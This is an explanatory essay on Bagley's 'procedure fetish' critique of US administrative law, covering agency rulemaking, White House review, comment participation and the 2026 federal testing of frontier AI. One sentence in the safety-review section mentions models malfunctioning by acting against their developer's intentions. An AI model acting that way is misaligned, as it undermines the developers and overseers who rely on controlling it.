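# The "procedure fetish" critique of administrative law and the oversight of frontier AI

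## How US agencies make decisions, and what AI oversight means

The "procedure fetish" critique is an argument about US administrative law, which governs how federal agencies make decisions and how courts check them. Nicholas Bagley, a law professor at the University of Michigan, gave the critique its name. His paper *The Procedure Fetish* (2019) argues that many of the procedures agencies must follow hamper their work without doing much for legitimacy or accountability. The argument is relevant to artificial intelligence because in 2026 the US government began to intervene in the release of the most capable AI models. Anyone designing oversight of those models must decide how many steps the government has to complete before it acts, and how many a company has to complete before it releases a model.

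### Where an agency's power comes from

A federal agency, such as the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) or the Department of Commerce, is a US government body that carries out laws Congress has passed. Congress usually writes a general instruction into a statute, such as a duty to keep a pollutant at a safe level, and delegates the details to an agency, often with the power to make regulations, grant licenses or punish violations. An agency has only the powers that statutes give it, and a court can cancel an action that exceeds them.

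That limit already matters for AI. President Trump's June 2026 executive order set up a voluntary scheme for government testing of advanced models. An article in Just Security, an online law and policy journal, argued that he could not lawfully have made the scheme mandatory without relying on an existing statute or getting a new one from Congress.

The Administrative Procedure Act (APA) of 1946 is the main statute governing how federal agencies must act. It sets default procedures and lets courts review agency actions. The APA defines "agency" broadly, but *An Introduction to Judicial Review of Federal Agency Action* (Congressional Research Service, 2025) explains that the definition excludes Congress and the courts, and that the Supreme Court has read it to exclude the president as well. Anyone who wants to use the APA to challenge a presidential order therefore generally has to wait until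 an agency acts on the order, and then challenge the agency.

### Rules, guidance, orders and inaction

Agency action can take several forms, and the procedures that apply depend on the form. Suppose Congress gave an agency the power to make AI developers report serious security breaches.

A rule, also called a regulation, applies to everyone it describes and has the force of law. For example, a rule might require every AI developer above a certain size to report a breach within a week or pay a fine. Guidance explains how the agency reads the law or plans to use its powers, as in a memo on which breaches it regards as "serious." A developer who ignores the memo has not broken the law, but ignoring it may be unwise because the same agency will decide whom to pursue. An agency can issue guidance without asking the public first, which makes guidance much faster than a rule and a tempting substitute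 for one. Bagley recounts that since the 1970s, courts have examined whether guidance documents are binding in effect and have struck down those that were really rules.

An agency issues an order to decide a single case, such as whether to fine a particular company for reporting late or whether to grant a license. Lawyers call this adjudication, even when there is nothing like a trial.

The agency might also decide not to act, by turning down a petition for a breach-reporting rule, or it might simply never write one. The APA counts a "failure to act" as a kind of agency action, and courts can compel action that an agency has unlawfully withheld or unreasonably delayed. In *Massachusetts v. EPA* (2007), the Supreme Court reviewed the EPA's refusal to regulate greenhouse gases and rebuked the agency for declining even to say whether they contribute to climate change. But the Congressional Research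 Service notes that a plaintiff must challenge a particular action or omission and cannot ask a judge to improve a whole program.

Much of what officials do fits none of these forms. Some courts have refused to review press releases and negotiating positions because they are not rules, orders or sanctions under the APA. An official who phones a company to ask it to postpone a product has probably not issued a rule or an order either, so the request is quick to make and hard to challenge.

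### Comment, impact statements, courts and the White House

In notice-and-comment rulemaking, an agency publishes a proposed rule, takes written comments from anyone, answers the important ones and issues the final rule with its reasons. The APA also provides for formal rulemaking, which requires a trial-like hearing, but Garvey (2017), in *A Brief Overview of Rulemaking and Judicial Review*, reports that agencies rarely use it and issue the vast majority of rules through notice and comment.

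An impact statement is a written study of an action's likely effects that an agency must finish before it acts. The National Environmental Policy Act of 1969 (NEPA) requires the best-known kind, for major federal actions that significantly affect the environment. An AI impact assessment is a similar study of an AI system's likely effects, written by the agency or company that builds or uses the system.

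Court review begins when someone with a concrete injury sues over an agency's final action. The judge can set the action aside if the agency lacked the power to take it, skipped a required step, or acted in an "arbitrary and capricious" way. To apply that last test, courts conduct hard-look review, asking whether the agency considered the relevant evidence and gave adequate reasons.

The Office of Information and Regulatory Affairs (OIRA), a small office inside the president's budget agency, handles White House review. Agencies send OIRA their most significant draft rules, and it examines their costs and benefits and whether they fit the president's priorities. Agencies generally do not publish these rules without OIRA's clearance.

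A major rule goes through most of these procedures in sequence. The agency studies the problem and writes a draft, OIRA reviews it, the public comments, the agency revises and responds, OIRA reviews the result, and the agency publishes the final text. A 1996 statute then delays the rule from taking effect for sixty days to give Congress a chance to block it. Companies can often sue immediately, before the agency has enforced the rule against anyone.

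### How a short statute grew

Very little of this appears in the text of the 1946 Act. The Administrative Conference of the United States (ACUS), in *Administrative Procedure Act*, traces the law to 1939, when President Roosevelt had his attorney general appoint a committee, under Dean Acheson, to study how agencies worked. Congress meant the Act to calm lawyers and businesses alarmed by the New Deal and wartime government, and its demands on rulemaking were light. An agency had to announce the "subjects and issues" involved, let people comment, and attach a "concise general statement" of the rule's basis and purpose.

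Courts created much of this procedure. In Bagley's account, liberal lawyers of the 1960s and 1970s stopped trusting agencies as neutral experts and came to fear capture, in which an agency's decisions favor a narrow interest, usually the industry it regulates. Conservatives, who worried that the new environmental and safety agencies would be too zealous, also wanted legal limits. Judges responded to both concerns by reading the APA to require detailed proposals, disclosure of the evidence behind them and public answers to every comment that a court might later think important. If the final rule strayed too far from the proposal, the agency had to start over. In 1967 the Supreme Court endorsed lawsuits against rules before enforcement, and in the following decade lower courts made compliance with NEPA a regular subject of litigation. In 1978 the Supreme Court told lower courts to stop inventing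 procedures, but most of these were already settled law.

Congress and presidents also added procedures. The Freedom of Information Act (1966, much strengthened in 1974) opened agency records, and later statutes opened the meetings of advisory committees and regulatory commissions. Congress created the Office of Information and Regulatory Affairs (OIRA) in 1980 to limit paperwork. A year later, President Reagan gave it the power to hold up major rules, except those of independent agencies. Many expected President Clinton to abolish that power, but he kept it and set a ninety-day limit on reviews. After Republicans won control of Congress in 1994, lawmakers required further analyses of costs to state and local governments and to small businesses, and allowed court challenges to the small-business analysis. Bagley tells this history as a critic. The cases and statutes are not in dispute, but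 a defender of the system would say more about the agency failures that prompted them.

### Frontier AI and AI safety review

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. In *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, the Center for American Progress, a think tank, calls the term a moving benchmark because a model qualifies by matching or exceeding the best models of the day, so the same model can drop out of the category a year later. The Center puts OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind clearly ahead among US developers, and says Meta, Nvidia, Microsoft and the Chinese companies DeepSeek and Moonshot AI are also building frontier models.

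A moving benchmark is awkward for lawmaking because a law has to specify who is covered. The June 2026 order defines a "covered frontier model" by a classified threshold for skill at cyber operations. The Federation of American Scientists, in *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026), points out that the order gives no public definition. Outsiders therefore cannot tell which models it covers, and a model could be at the frontier in the ordinary sense without being "covered."

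In an AI safety review, a developer, an outside evaluator or a government examines the dangers of a frontier model before or after its release. In a typical test, evaluators give the model a dangerous task, such as breaking into a simulated computer network, and measure how far it gets. The dangers include deliberate misuse and malfunction, for instance when a model acts against its developer's intentions.

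An agency that reviews an AI model may lack the separate legal power needed to block its release based on the findings. The government's current testing agreements with AI companies, for example, are all voluntary. In May 2026, NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* announced that Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI would let a federal center evaluate their models before release. Axios's *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) reported that similar agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI, first made in 2024, were continuing on renegotiated terms.

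### The US bodies that examine frontier models

As of late 2026 three bodies matter most.

- The Department of Commerce houses the testing center and administers export controls, which it applied to two Anthropic models on June 12, 2026, removing them from public access.
- The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of Commerce's National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), is industry's main contact point for testing. It makes the voluntary agreements and runs unclassified evaluations, with a focus on cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons.
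- The National Security Agency (NSA), the military's signals-intelligence agency, supplies the classified side. Under the June order, whose text the Federal Register printed as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), its director decides which models count as covered frontier models.

Dinner (2026), in *'We are getting a lot of pressure from the administrator himself'*, describes an executive order that renamed AI "super intelligence" across the government. NIST's page for CAISI is now titled *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, but the office is the same. The new term does not signal a technical finding. Some experts consider it more aspirational than accurate, according to Terrill (2026), in *What AI's rebrand to 'super intelligence' means for the Pentagon*.

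The Treasury and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency share responsibility for designing the voluntary scheme. In October the president also announced a "Super Intelligence Force" under the Director of National Intelligence (Carter 2026, *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton*).

The organization chart is probably a poor guide to who decides. Reuters, in *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026), relayed a report that three senior CAISSI officials would move to the White House and answer to its science and cyber directors, whom the commerce secretary had invited six months earlier to co-manage the center. An Associated Press story, run by PBS News as *AP sources* (2026), also described a request that the center's officials report informally to a White House office. ABC News' version, *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026),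 describes a tiny center that has no permanent leader and has stopped publishing its research. Senator Ted Budd had asked about a halt to publication in June, in his office's *CAISI Letter* (2026). Much of this comes from unnamed officials, but the accounts support the same conclusion. The APA would not have prevented such changes, since it exempts an agency's internal organization from notice and comment.

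### Whom a procedure binds

Procedures in AI oversight can apply to an agency that regulates AI, an agency that uses it, or a company that develops it. People often say "AI regulation is slow" or "AI needs more safeguards" without saying which they mean.

The regulator in the breach-reporting example has to take comments and give reasons before its rule can bind any developer, and it may have to defend the rule in court afterward. If those steps take three years, developers have no duty to report during that time.

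When an agency uses AI itself, a required test delays the government's own use of the tool. The tool might be a model that a benefits office buys to sort applications or one that the military builds into a weapon. The Arms Control Association, in *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance*, quotes a Trump administration memorandum that orders testing and verification of AI systems across the national security agencies. On the civilian side, NIST lists an agreement under which its center supports the evaluation of AI when the government buys it. One agency can both oversee and use AI. The NSA judges private companies' models and is also among the national security agencies whose own AI needs testing.

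An AI developer can have duties too, such as testing a model for dangerous abilities or reporting an accident. These duties take time and money and may delay a product, but they do not slow the government down.

Bagley defines proceduralism as the formal legal obstacles an agency must get past to complete an action. The definition covers both kinds of agency but not the company, and it excludes steps that an agency adopts for itself and can drop at will.

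In practice, duties on companies and duties on agencies are often linked. A duty on developers usually must come from a statute or a rule, and if it comes from a rule, the agency must first complete its own procedures. Licensing links the two even more closely, because the company has to apply and the agency has to decide. Who bears the burden of a slow decision depends on whether the company may release its model while it waits.

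## Bagley's argument against procedure, premise by premise

Bagley's article is about the agency's side of that wait. His argument has five premises and a conclusion, though he does not number them.

1. Every step that the law requires of an agency takes staff time and delays the action.
2. Delay favors whatever arrangement already exists, and so does giving judges or White House officials the power to stop an action.
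3. The effect is not politically neutral, because courts and the White House check agencies that act much more closely than agencies that do nothing.
4. Procedure does less for the legitimacy of agencies than lawyers assume.
5. Procedure does less to prevent capture than lawyers assume, and sometimes makes it worse.
6. Lawmakers and judges should therefore be suspicious of new procedures and cut back old ones.

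Few critics dispute that procedure takes time. They disagree about whom the delay helps, and about what to do.

Bagley objects to steps that an agency must complete even when it can see that they serve no purpose, not to procedures in general. He calls the choice among procedures an "optimization problem" of balancing efficiency, legal rights and public accountability, and he admits that there is little good evidence on how most procedures affect that balance. He thinks agencies would remain under control with fewer procedures, because Congress could still rewrite their powers, the president could still supervise them, and they would keep their internal procedures, which are sometimes stricter than the law requires.

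### What a required step costs

Some required steps, such as publishing a rule in the Federal Register, the government's daily journal, take almost no effort. But most take staff away from other work, and steps that look reasonable individually can do serious damage together. Bagley draws on Herbert Simon, who studied how organizations make decisions, to explain why procedures cause delay. The managers who have to sign off on a required study are usually overseeing several other projects, so each new requirement adds to the work waiting for the same few people. A study that takes a day to read may wait weeks before one of them has time for it.

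Statecraft's *How Bureaucracy is Breaking Government*, an interview with Bagley and two former White House budget officials recorded just before the 2024 election, gives a small example. Under the Paperwork Reduction Act, the 1980 law that created OIRA, an agency needed the office's approval before asking more than ten people the same question. Congress had long mailed forms in mind. Decades later, the requirement also applied to a Veterans Affairs team that wanted to show veterans a draft web form and ask whether they understood it, and the review could take six to eight months. (OIRA lifted the requirement for this kind of testing after the recording.) Bagley complained that OIRA's staff see the forms they improve but not the feedback that agencies gave up on collecting.

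Jenny Mattingley, one of the former officials, described a problem that Bagley's definition of proceduralism leaves out. Agencies add their own steps to stay out of trouble, and twenty years later nobody has the job of removing them. If agencies seldom drop their voluntary steps, repealing legal requirements will save less time than Bagley expects. Kirgis (2024), in *Dissecting the Procedure Fetish*, blames the same caution and thinks lawyers are only a symptom of it. As a Massachusetts state employee, he spent most of two years protecting data privacy while the analysis kept getting delayed. His managers knew that newspapers would report a leak but not a slightly better program.

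Some critics on the left think Bagley blames the wrong cause. Moynihan, in *A Conversation Worth Having*, stresses underfunding and points out that the EPA had fewer climate scientists than twenty years earlier. Democracy Journal's *Rethinking State Capacity* accuses reformers who share Bagley's view of relying on anecdotes, such as California's failure to build high-speed rail, and of blaming excessive procedure when the problem is underdeveloped institutions. The two explanations are compatible, since each extra study burdens an agency more when it is short of scientists. Bagley himself puts resource constraints first when he lists the usual causes of bad agency decisions. But the critics give a reason to doubt that cutting procedure alone would achieve much.

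### How delay and gatekeepers protect the status quo

Delay helps opponents of an agency's action. It gives them time to lobby Congress and the White House, build coalitions and threaten to withhold support for the agency's other plans. It can also let them block it without winning the argument, because an election or a new agency head may remove the support the action depends on.

Some procedures, such as OIRA review, also let an outside body stop an action completely. In the figures Bagley used, from 2013 and 2016, OIRA had about four dozen employees and reviewed between 415 and 831 significant agency actions a year, or roughly nine to seventeen for each employee. Lisa Heinzerling, who had worked at the EPA, reported that many rules stayed at OIRA long past the official deadline, some for years. Cass Sunstein, who ran OIRA under President Obama, has argued that when a review looks delayed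 from outside, important questions are usually still under discussion.

Bagley answers that the discussion takes time, whatever its value. He also points out that OIRA can reject a rule but can do little to make an agency write one. This gives an agency with an ambitious plan a reason to fear the office that an idle agency doesn't have. Some agencies weaken a rule in advance to avoid OIRA's attention.

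Courts similarly influence many agency decisions that they never review. Challengers win about one case in three, so agencies drop plans that are likely to end in a lawsuit, soften them, or spend staff time making them easier to defend in court.

All this favors the status quo, but the status quo may be liberal. During Trump's first term, courts repeatedly blocked agencies that tried to suspend Obama-era rules without completing the required steps. Bagley cites an account in which New Dealers in Congress accepted the APA in 1946 because it would protect their achievements from a future Republican president.

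Aaron Nielson, a law professor, goes further in *Sticky Regulations* (2018). If a rule is hard to repeal, he argues, companies can trust it to last and will invest in complying with it, so slow procedure can help an agency reach its long-term goals. Bagley replies that this works only if the rule offers companies a choice of ways to comply, one of which needs a large upfront investment, and the agency prefers that one. He expects such cases to be rare. He also finds it odd to praise procedure for encouraging an investment that the agency did not care about enough to require.

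That reply deals with Nielson's mechanism, but the underlying idea is broader. In *The first two eras of administrative procedure*, Mechanick (2026) rejects the assumption that fewer constraints always give an executive more power. Companies plan around many kinds of government commitment, and they value a commitment more if the next administration cannot easily withdraw it.

### Why inaction is safer than action

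Sunstein and Adrian Vermeule, in *Libertarian Administrative Law* (2015), deny that administrative law as a whole leans toward either side. They concede that letting companies challenge agencies in court is a libertarian feature, but the same law also checks deregulation. In *State Farm* (1983), a case about car safety, the Supreme Court refused to apply an easier test to an agency abandoning a requirement than to one imposing it.

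Bagley accepts this as a description of how lawyers justify the law, but not of how the law works in practice. Although nearly everyone can agree that agencies should give good reasons, a duty to give them may still burden one side more than the other. His evidence is the range of ways an agency can reduce regulation without having to defend itself to anyone.

| | When the agency regulates more | When it regulates less |
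|---|---|---|
| Enforcement | It may have to convince an administrative judge and then a court that the penalty is lawful and reasonable. | It need not justify a decision not to enforce (*Heckler v. Chaney*, 1985). |
| New rules | Companies can sue over the rule. | It can turn down a request for a rule by pointing to limited staff or bad timing. |
| Guidance | OIRA reviews significant documents, and courts strike down those that are binding in effect. | OIRA does not review a withdrawal, and lawsuits over one are rare. |
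| Who can sue | A company can point to its compliance costs. | People whom a rule would protect often have only a small added risk, which courts may not count as an injury. |

The court decided *Public Citizen v. NHTSA* on the ground in the last row. A group representing drivers argued that a federal safety standard was too weak, and the court dismissed the case because it considered the added risk to any one driver too speculative. Bagley also describes two changes in enforcement under Trump that no court could do anything about: EPA actions against polluters fell steeply, and the agency moved investigators of environmental crime onto its administrator's security detail.

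Even *Massachusetts v. EPA*, the case most helpful to Sunstein and Vermeule, had little immediate effect. The Supreme Court set aside the EPA's refusal to regulate greenhouse gases but did not order it to regulate. The agency had no deadline, and it stalled until President Bush left office. Sunstein and Vermeule's earlier article, *The Law of "Not Now"* (2014), identified three limits on inaction: an agency may not miss a statutory deadline, ignore an instruction from Congress, or delay so long that it abandons its duties. Bagley notes that most possible actions have no deadline or instruction, and that Sunstein and Vermeule themselves expect courts to do little about agencies that abandon their duties.

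Bagley also argues that the imbalance grows as the world changes. Old rules come to look outdated, which makes them easy to repeal, while new risks call for new rules, which are hard to adopt. His examples in 2019 included driverless cars and artificial intelligence.

Bagley makes a good case that an agency runs less legal risk by doing nothing. It is less clear that this amounts to a libertarian tilt, because that depends on what each political side wants from government. Rahman (2025) argues that the emerging consensus on the American right combines dismantling some administrative capacities with strengthening others, and is not simply about free markets. He gives unchecked immigration enforcement as an example of how such capacities can be used to dominate people. Procedures that slow an expanding agency hinder that program.

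Bagley's own position also seems to have changed. In the Statecraft interview, he told conservatives that agencies under attack in the courts do the same things worse rather than doing less, and that an effective agency can be good at removing old rules. If so, procedure does not serve libertarians well either, which is hard to reconcile with his 2019 claim that it favors their agenda "on net and over time."

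### Legal legitimacy

When someone complains that a procedure is burdensome, lawyers often reply that it makes the agency legitimate. Bagley thinks this reply confuses a legal claim, that the agency's power is constitutionally sound, with a sociological one, that people accept its authority.

Bagley rejects the usual view that public comment, written reasons and court review make up for a constitutional defect in agencies. The supposed defect is that the Constitution divides power among Congress, the president and the courts, yet a single agency may write rules, enforce them and judge violations, and nobody elects its staff. Agencies have combined these functions since the First Congress. Congress creates them by ordinary statute and can abolish them the same way. In 2013 Justice Scalia wrote for the Supreme Court that agencies exercise executive power when they make rules and decide cases,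 even if the work looks legislative or judicial.

He also argues that procedure cannot resolve the worry. Constitutional agencies do not need procedure to justify them, and a comment period will not fix an unconstitutional agency, because courts do not generally accept a convenient substitute for what the Constitution requires. Someone who defends procedure on this ground can therefore always ask for more of it.

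Bagley calls the period since the 1970s a failed half-century experiment in using strict procedure to persuade opponents to accept federal agencies. Pestritto (2025), for example, still describes the Progressive Era as an assault on the founders' constitutional vision and presents Trump's second term as a project to take power back from a permanent bureaucratic class.

Bagley's view that it is too late for constitutional doubts about agencies has held up less well. The Supreme Court overruled *Humphrey's Executor* in *Trump v. Slaughter* (2026), according to a review in the online law journal Jotwell. That precedent had let Congress limit the president's power to fire the leaders of independent agencies. The agencies still exist, but the president has more control over them.

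Some legal defenses of procedure do not depend on suspicion of agencies. Froomkin (2023), in *The Death of Administrative Law*, argues that a duty to give reasons ties an agency to the considerations that Congress chose to make relevant, so Congress can use the agency's expertise without giving up its own plan. Bagley grants that agencies may owe the public an explanation. He denies that this settles how detailed the explanation must be, when the agency must give it, whether a judge should examine it, or what should happen if it falls short. A person could therefore accept Froomkin's argument about reasons and still agree with Bagley about hard-look review.

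### Public acceptance

On the sociological claim, Bagley points out that several powerful agencies with few procedural constraints enjoy wide respect. The Federal Reserve sets interest rates without notice and comment, OIRA does not review its rules, and courts largely do not interfere with its oversight of banks. In a 2018 survey, 63 percent of Americans viewed the Fed favorably and 19 percent unfavorably. The APA exempts military functions from its usual requirements, and public confidence in the military has stayed high. The Internal Revenue Service long ignored many of the procedures that bind other agencies, yet most people kept paying their taxes even where the risk of punishment was low.

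These examples show that an agency can earn respect without much procedure, but not that procedure makes no difference, since people may admire the military for reasons unrelated to how it makes rules. Police departments, another of Bagley's examples, fit his argument badly. He reports that 57 percent of Americans had high confidence in the police in 2017, but he also says that the legitimacy of the police is in question in minority communities. He also accepts that formal procedures can increase people's respect for an agency when their own rights are at stake. He is most skeptical that procedures have this effect on corporations, which he expects to obey an agency when disobedience would cost them more.

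Procedure can also make an agency look incompetent, and Bagley's main example is a wetlands dispute. The Supreme Court had twice ruled that the EPA and the Army Corps of Engineers were reading the Clean Water Act too broadly, so in 2014 the agencies proposed a new definition of the waters it covers. For wetlands near other protected waters, they suggested a loose test of "reasonable proximity" and asked whether a fixed distance would be better. The rulemaking drew more than a million comments. Most comments on nearby waters called the proposed definition too vague and too broad, and the most common request was for a clear line.

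The agencies put distance limits in the final rule. Several states then sued, arguing that it differed too much from the proposal, although many of them had asked for such limits themselves. An appeals court blocked the rule nationwide. The Trump administration later suspended it, and another court struck down the suspension because the agencies had skipped notice and comment. When Bagley wrote, seventeen years after the Supreme Court's first ruling, about half the states were under the new rule and the rest were under older rules of doubtful legality. The agencies got into legal trouble partly because they had listened to the comments, though we can't tell from one case how often this happens.

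### Capture

People who argue that procedure prevents capture usually say that openness lets the public push back against industry. Bagley objects that procedural rights benefit organized industries more than the public. Anyone may comment on a rule, request documents or sue, but doing so well takes money, time and expertise, and organized industries have more of all three.

The Freedom of Information Act illustrates the problem. Its supporters meant it for journalists and watchdog groups, but research by Margaret Kwoka, which Bagley relies on, found that businesses are the heaviest users. They request records to learn about competitors, to advise investors on what a regulator is likely to do, or to resell the data. Their requests probably delay answers to everyone else, and processing them takes up agency staff time. David Pozen, a law professor, has proposed that agencies publish more information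 without waiting for a request, which would preserve transparency and reduce the advantage of those who can file thousands of requests.

Business is also the main participant in public comment. For related reasons, Bagley doubts that court review prevents capture. He does not claim that formally equal procedures always favor the powerful, and he concedes that capture is very hard to measure. Judging that an industry has too much influence requires deciding how much it should have, and people disagree about that.

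Evidence about who uses a procedure does not show what would happen without it. In two studies that Bagley cites, companies dominated the private meetings and phone calls that took place before an agency published its proposal, and he thinks their advantage there is even larger than in formal comment. He argues that courts cause this by making it risky for an agency to change a rule after proposing it, so the real bargaining happens earlier. He may be right, but if Congress replaced formal comment with informal consultation, industry might be left with the channel where its advantage is largest.

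### From suspicion to pruning

The procedures Bagley wants to reconsider include OIRA review, lawsuits that challenge rules before agencies enforce them, the case law that defeated the wetlands rule, and nationwide injunctions. He wants lawyers to start out skeptical of each procedure and ask what it does at a particular agency.

Bagley himself says that good evidence is lacking, and a lack of evidence does not favor either side. His presumption against procedure comes from his view of which mistakes are worse. He fears a government too weak to deal with climate change, inequality and corporate abuses. Someone who fears government more could accept every premise about cost and delay and still conclude that the procedures work as intended. Bagley is open about this, and wrote in a blog post announcing the article that its main target was his "friends on the left."

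Jeffrey Pojanowski's 2019 review in Jotwell is mostly admiring (he says the article will change how he teaches), and he predicts the same division. He expects resistance from small-government critics, who see judge-made procedures as a second-best way to restrain agencies they would rather not have. He expects support from scholars of several political persuasions who think the courts have strayed from the APA. He disagrees with Bagley about Congress and is more open to requiring its approval for major rules, an idea Bagley counts among Republican attempts to pile on procedure.

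*Progressive Textualism in Administrative Law*, Kovacs's response in the *Michigan Law Review*'s online companion, is about law more than politics. Kovacs agrees with nearly everything in Bagley's article but says he never explains where binding administrative law should come from. Her answer is the text of the APA, read in light of its history and applied to present circumstances. She argues that judges had no basis in that text for the disclosure and explanation duties they added to rulemaking. A court that agreed could cut back those requirements without waiting for Congress.

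Relying on the APA's text has become a more realistic strategy since Kovacs wrote. Wildermuth (2026) finds that the Supreme Court's recent APA cases stay close to the statute's original text, while its constitutional cases support strong presidential control. But following the text can also add procedure. Kovacs acknowledges that a faithful reading might require trial-like hearings for more rules, which would slow agencies considerably. She also thinks the Act's plain language covers the president, whom the Court has excluded. And following the APA's text wouldn't remove burdens that Congress or the president imposed separately, such as the Paperwork Reduction Act or OIRA review.

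Thomas Burke and Jeb Barnes, two political scientists, doubt that pruning procedures will be enough. In an essay for the Niskanen Center, they argue that proceduralism has deeper roots than Bagley suggests. Americans on both the left and the right distrust central authority, they say, and lawsuits let them avoid relying on it. They retell Robert Kagan's study of Oakland's harbor, which the port wanted to deepen for larger ships. After Congress authorized the project in 1986, plan after plan for dumping the dredged mud ran into objections or lawsuits, though no court or agency firmly established that any of the plans was dangerous. A settlement with environmental and fishing groups did not help, since another fishing group was free to sue over it. The port finally dumped some of the mud in San Francisco Bay, as originally planned, and finished in 1995.

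Burke and Barnes conclude that no one had enough accepted authority to settle the matter. Removing the lawsuits would not create that authority. It would leave the decision to an agency that many people distrust, so reformers also have to give those people a reason to accept its judgment. Bagley's nearest answer is that agencies gain acceptance by being capable, prompt and fair, and that procedure keeps them from showing these qualities. That is plausible over the long run, but an agency would need the public's patience before it had results to show.

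By 2024 Bagley was also giving more attention to why reform is hard. In Statecraft he called procedure a one-way ratchet. Environmental groups, for example, get much of their power from NEPA and will fight to keep it, while the veteran with a bad web form has no lobby. He did not accept that fear of the other party's president justifies keeping these procedures, since voters can remove a government they dislike.

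His largest revision came a year later. In *The State Capacity Crisis*, Schleicher and Bagley (2025) treat procedure as one of three main causes of weak American government. Another is the limited finances of the states, which have to raise taxes or cut services in a recession. They still argue that administrative law favors groups organized well enough to exploit it, but they now write mainly about states and cities, which run the schools and police and build most infrastructure. A shorter version, SSRC's *The state capacity crisis*, calls it a mistake to mainly blame the federal government. Bagley has not withdrawn his criticism of federal procedure, but he no longer treats it as the main reason that American government struggles to get things done.

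## Public comment on rules and the pace of AI development

Federal procedure still determines how soon a binding rule for AI developers could take effect, and for most rules the main procedure is notice and comment. Bagley complains that it is slow and that most of the people who use it come from the industry the agency wants to regulate. Researchers have gathered evidence on both complaints by counting comments, meetings and rules and measuring how long rulemaking takes.

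### What the agency has to do

The agency's first formal step toward the breach-reporting rule is a notice in the Federal Register, which must contain all the detail and evidence that courts now demand. In *Rulemaking Ossification Is Real*, Pierce (2012) describes asking his law students to imagine leading the team that drafts such a notice for a major rule. They quickly conclude that the work will take thousands of hours and the notice will probably run to hundreds of pages.

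Companies comment on proposed rules partly as a legal precaution. Wagner, Barnes and Peters explain in *Rulemaking in the Shade* (2011) that anyone who fails to raise a detailed objection at this stage generally loses the right to raise it in court, so a company that might sue has a reason to object to everything. The agency can't tell which comments will matter to a judge, so in practice, Bagley writes, it answers all the substantive ones, often at punishing length. Industries can submit thousands of pages of technical material that smaller groups can't afford to rebut.

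The final rule must also be a "logical outgrowth" of the proposal, the test the states invoked against the wetlands rule. The test is fair enough, since people can't comment on a plan they haven't seen. It also makes cutting a requirement safer than adding one, because a deletion rarely takes anyone by surprise. An agency that wants to avoid a second round of comments therefore has a reason to prefer comments that weaken its rule.

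The test could be especially awkward for AI. Suppose the agency proposes to cover every developer that uses more than a certain amount of computation to train a model, and commenters persuade it that evaluating models' abilities would better identify the dangerous models. That might be the most useful thing the agency learns from the comments, but acting on it could mean restarting the rulemaking.

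### Who takes part

*A Bias Towards Business?* (2006), by the law professor Jason Yackee and the political scientist Susan Yackee, is one of the main studies of participation. They took ten rules from each of four agencies, from 1994 to 2001, and sorted almost 1,700 comments by sender. Business interests sent 57 percent of the comments, public interest groups 6 percent, and other nongovernmental organizations 22 percent. The Yackees also compared the comments with the final rules and found that only business commenters had influenced the rules. Business had more influence where it sent a larger share of the comments.

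Wagner and her coauthors found a wider gap in 90 EPA rules on toxic air pollution, each of which set limits for one industry, such as boat manufacturing. They used the EPA's index of documents for each rule. Industry sent 81 percent of the comments, an average of 35 per rule. Public interest groups sent 4 percent, and none on more than half of the rules.

The gap was much wider before the EPA had proposed a rule. Wagner and colleagues write that industry had at least 170 times as many informal contacts with the agency at this stage as public interest groups did, but their averages of 84 contacts per rule for industry and 0.7 for public interest groups work out to 120 times as many. These contacts can shape a rule from the start. In an interview they quote from earlier research, a company official described spending about nine months on a 300-page draft regulation, with technical data, and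 giving it to the EPA before the agency had really begun.

It is harder to show that industry got what it wanted. Student coders classified the significant changes between proposed and final rules and found that 83 percent weakened the rule. The EPA rejected about a third of the requests to weaken a rule and more than half of the requests to strengthen one. But the coders could not reliably tell large changes from small ones, and they often disagreed on some measures. An agency that expects pressure might also propose a stricter rule than it wants, planning to weaken it later, so a count of weakening changes would exaggerate industry's success.

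Public participation can be lopsided even when a rule attracts wide attention. The Volcker Rule, part of the 2010 financial reform law, restricts banks from making risky trades for their own profit. Krawiec, in *Don't "Screw Joe the Plummer"*, examined about 8,000 letters that regulators received before they proposed the detailed rule. Advocacy groups had organized a letter-writing campaign, and 91 percent of the letters were copies of a single form letter. The other letters from private citizens were mostly short and angry, and showed little sign that the writers knew what the technical dispute was about. The financial industry sent far fewer letters, but it researched and argued them carefully. Banks, their trade groups and their law firms also accounted for about 93 percent of the contacts in the meeting logs of five agencies.

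Even so, the reformers may have had some effect. The Nation's *The Volcker Rule* counted at least 111 meetings that regulators held with Wall Street groups and 18 with supporters of reform. The magazine still judged that the reformers had made a real difference to the final text, but that verdict is sympathetic, and Krawiec did not try to measure influence.

White House review gives lobbyists another chance to influence rules. Haeder and Yackee (2015), in *Influence and the Administrative Process*, studied more than 1,500 rules that went through this review. They found that rules were more likely to change when only business groups lobbied, but found no such pattern for public interest groups.

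Public comments on a frontier AI rule would probably resemble those on the Volcker Rule more than those on the limits for boat makers. Many people would write in, but most of the usable technical detail would come from the few companies that train the models.

### What comments are good for

Some of that imbalance is unsurprising if comments exist to supply facts, because the companies know how their systems work and what a requirement would cost. An EPA official in the same earlier research said the agency brings industry in early because otherwise "we don't fully understand what the hell we are regulating." An AI agency would similarly need to know, for example, how developers measure computation and which security incidents they can detect.

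But companies will supply facts like these without a comment period, as the EPA's 84 informal contacts per rule show. Formal comment adds a published proposal that everyone else can check, which they can't do with a private meeting they never hear about. A rival company, an academic or a safety group can point out that a threshold is easy to evade or that an industry cost estimate is inflated, and the agency has to reply.

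Research by the political scientist Maraam Dwidar, which she describes in an interview for the Niskanen Center's *How Bureaucrats Make Good Policy*, provides some evidence that agencies change rules in response to interest groups, especially when the comments come from coalitions of different kinds of organizations. This suggests that a small AI safety group would do better to recruit different kinds of organizations as allies than to organize thousands of identical letters.

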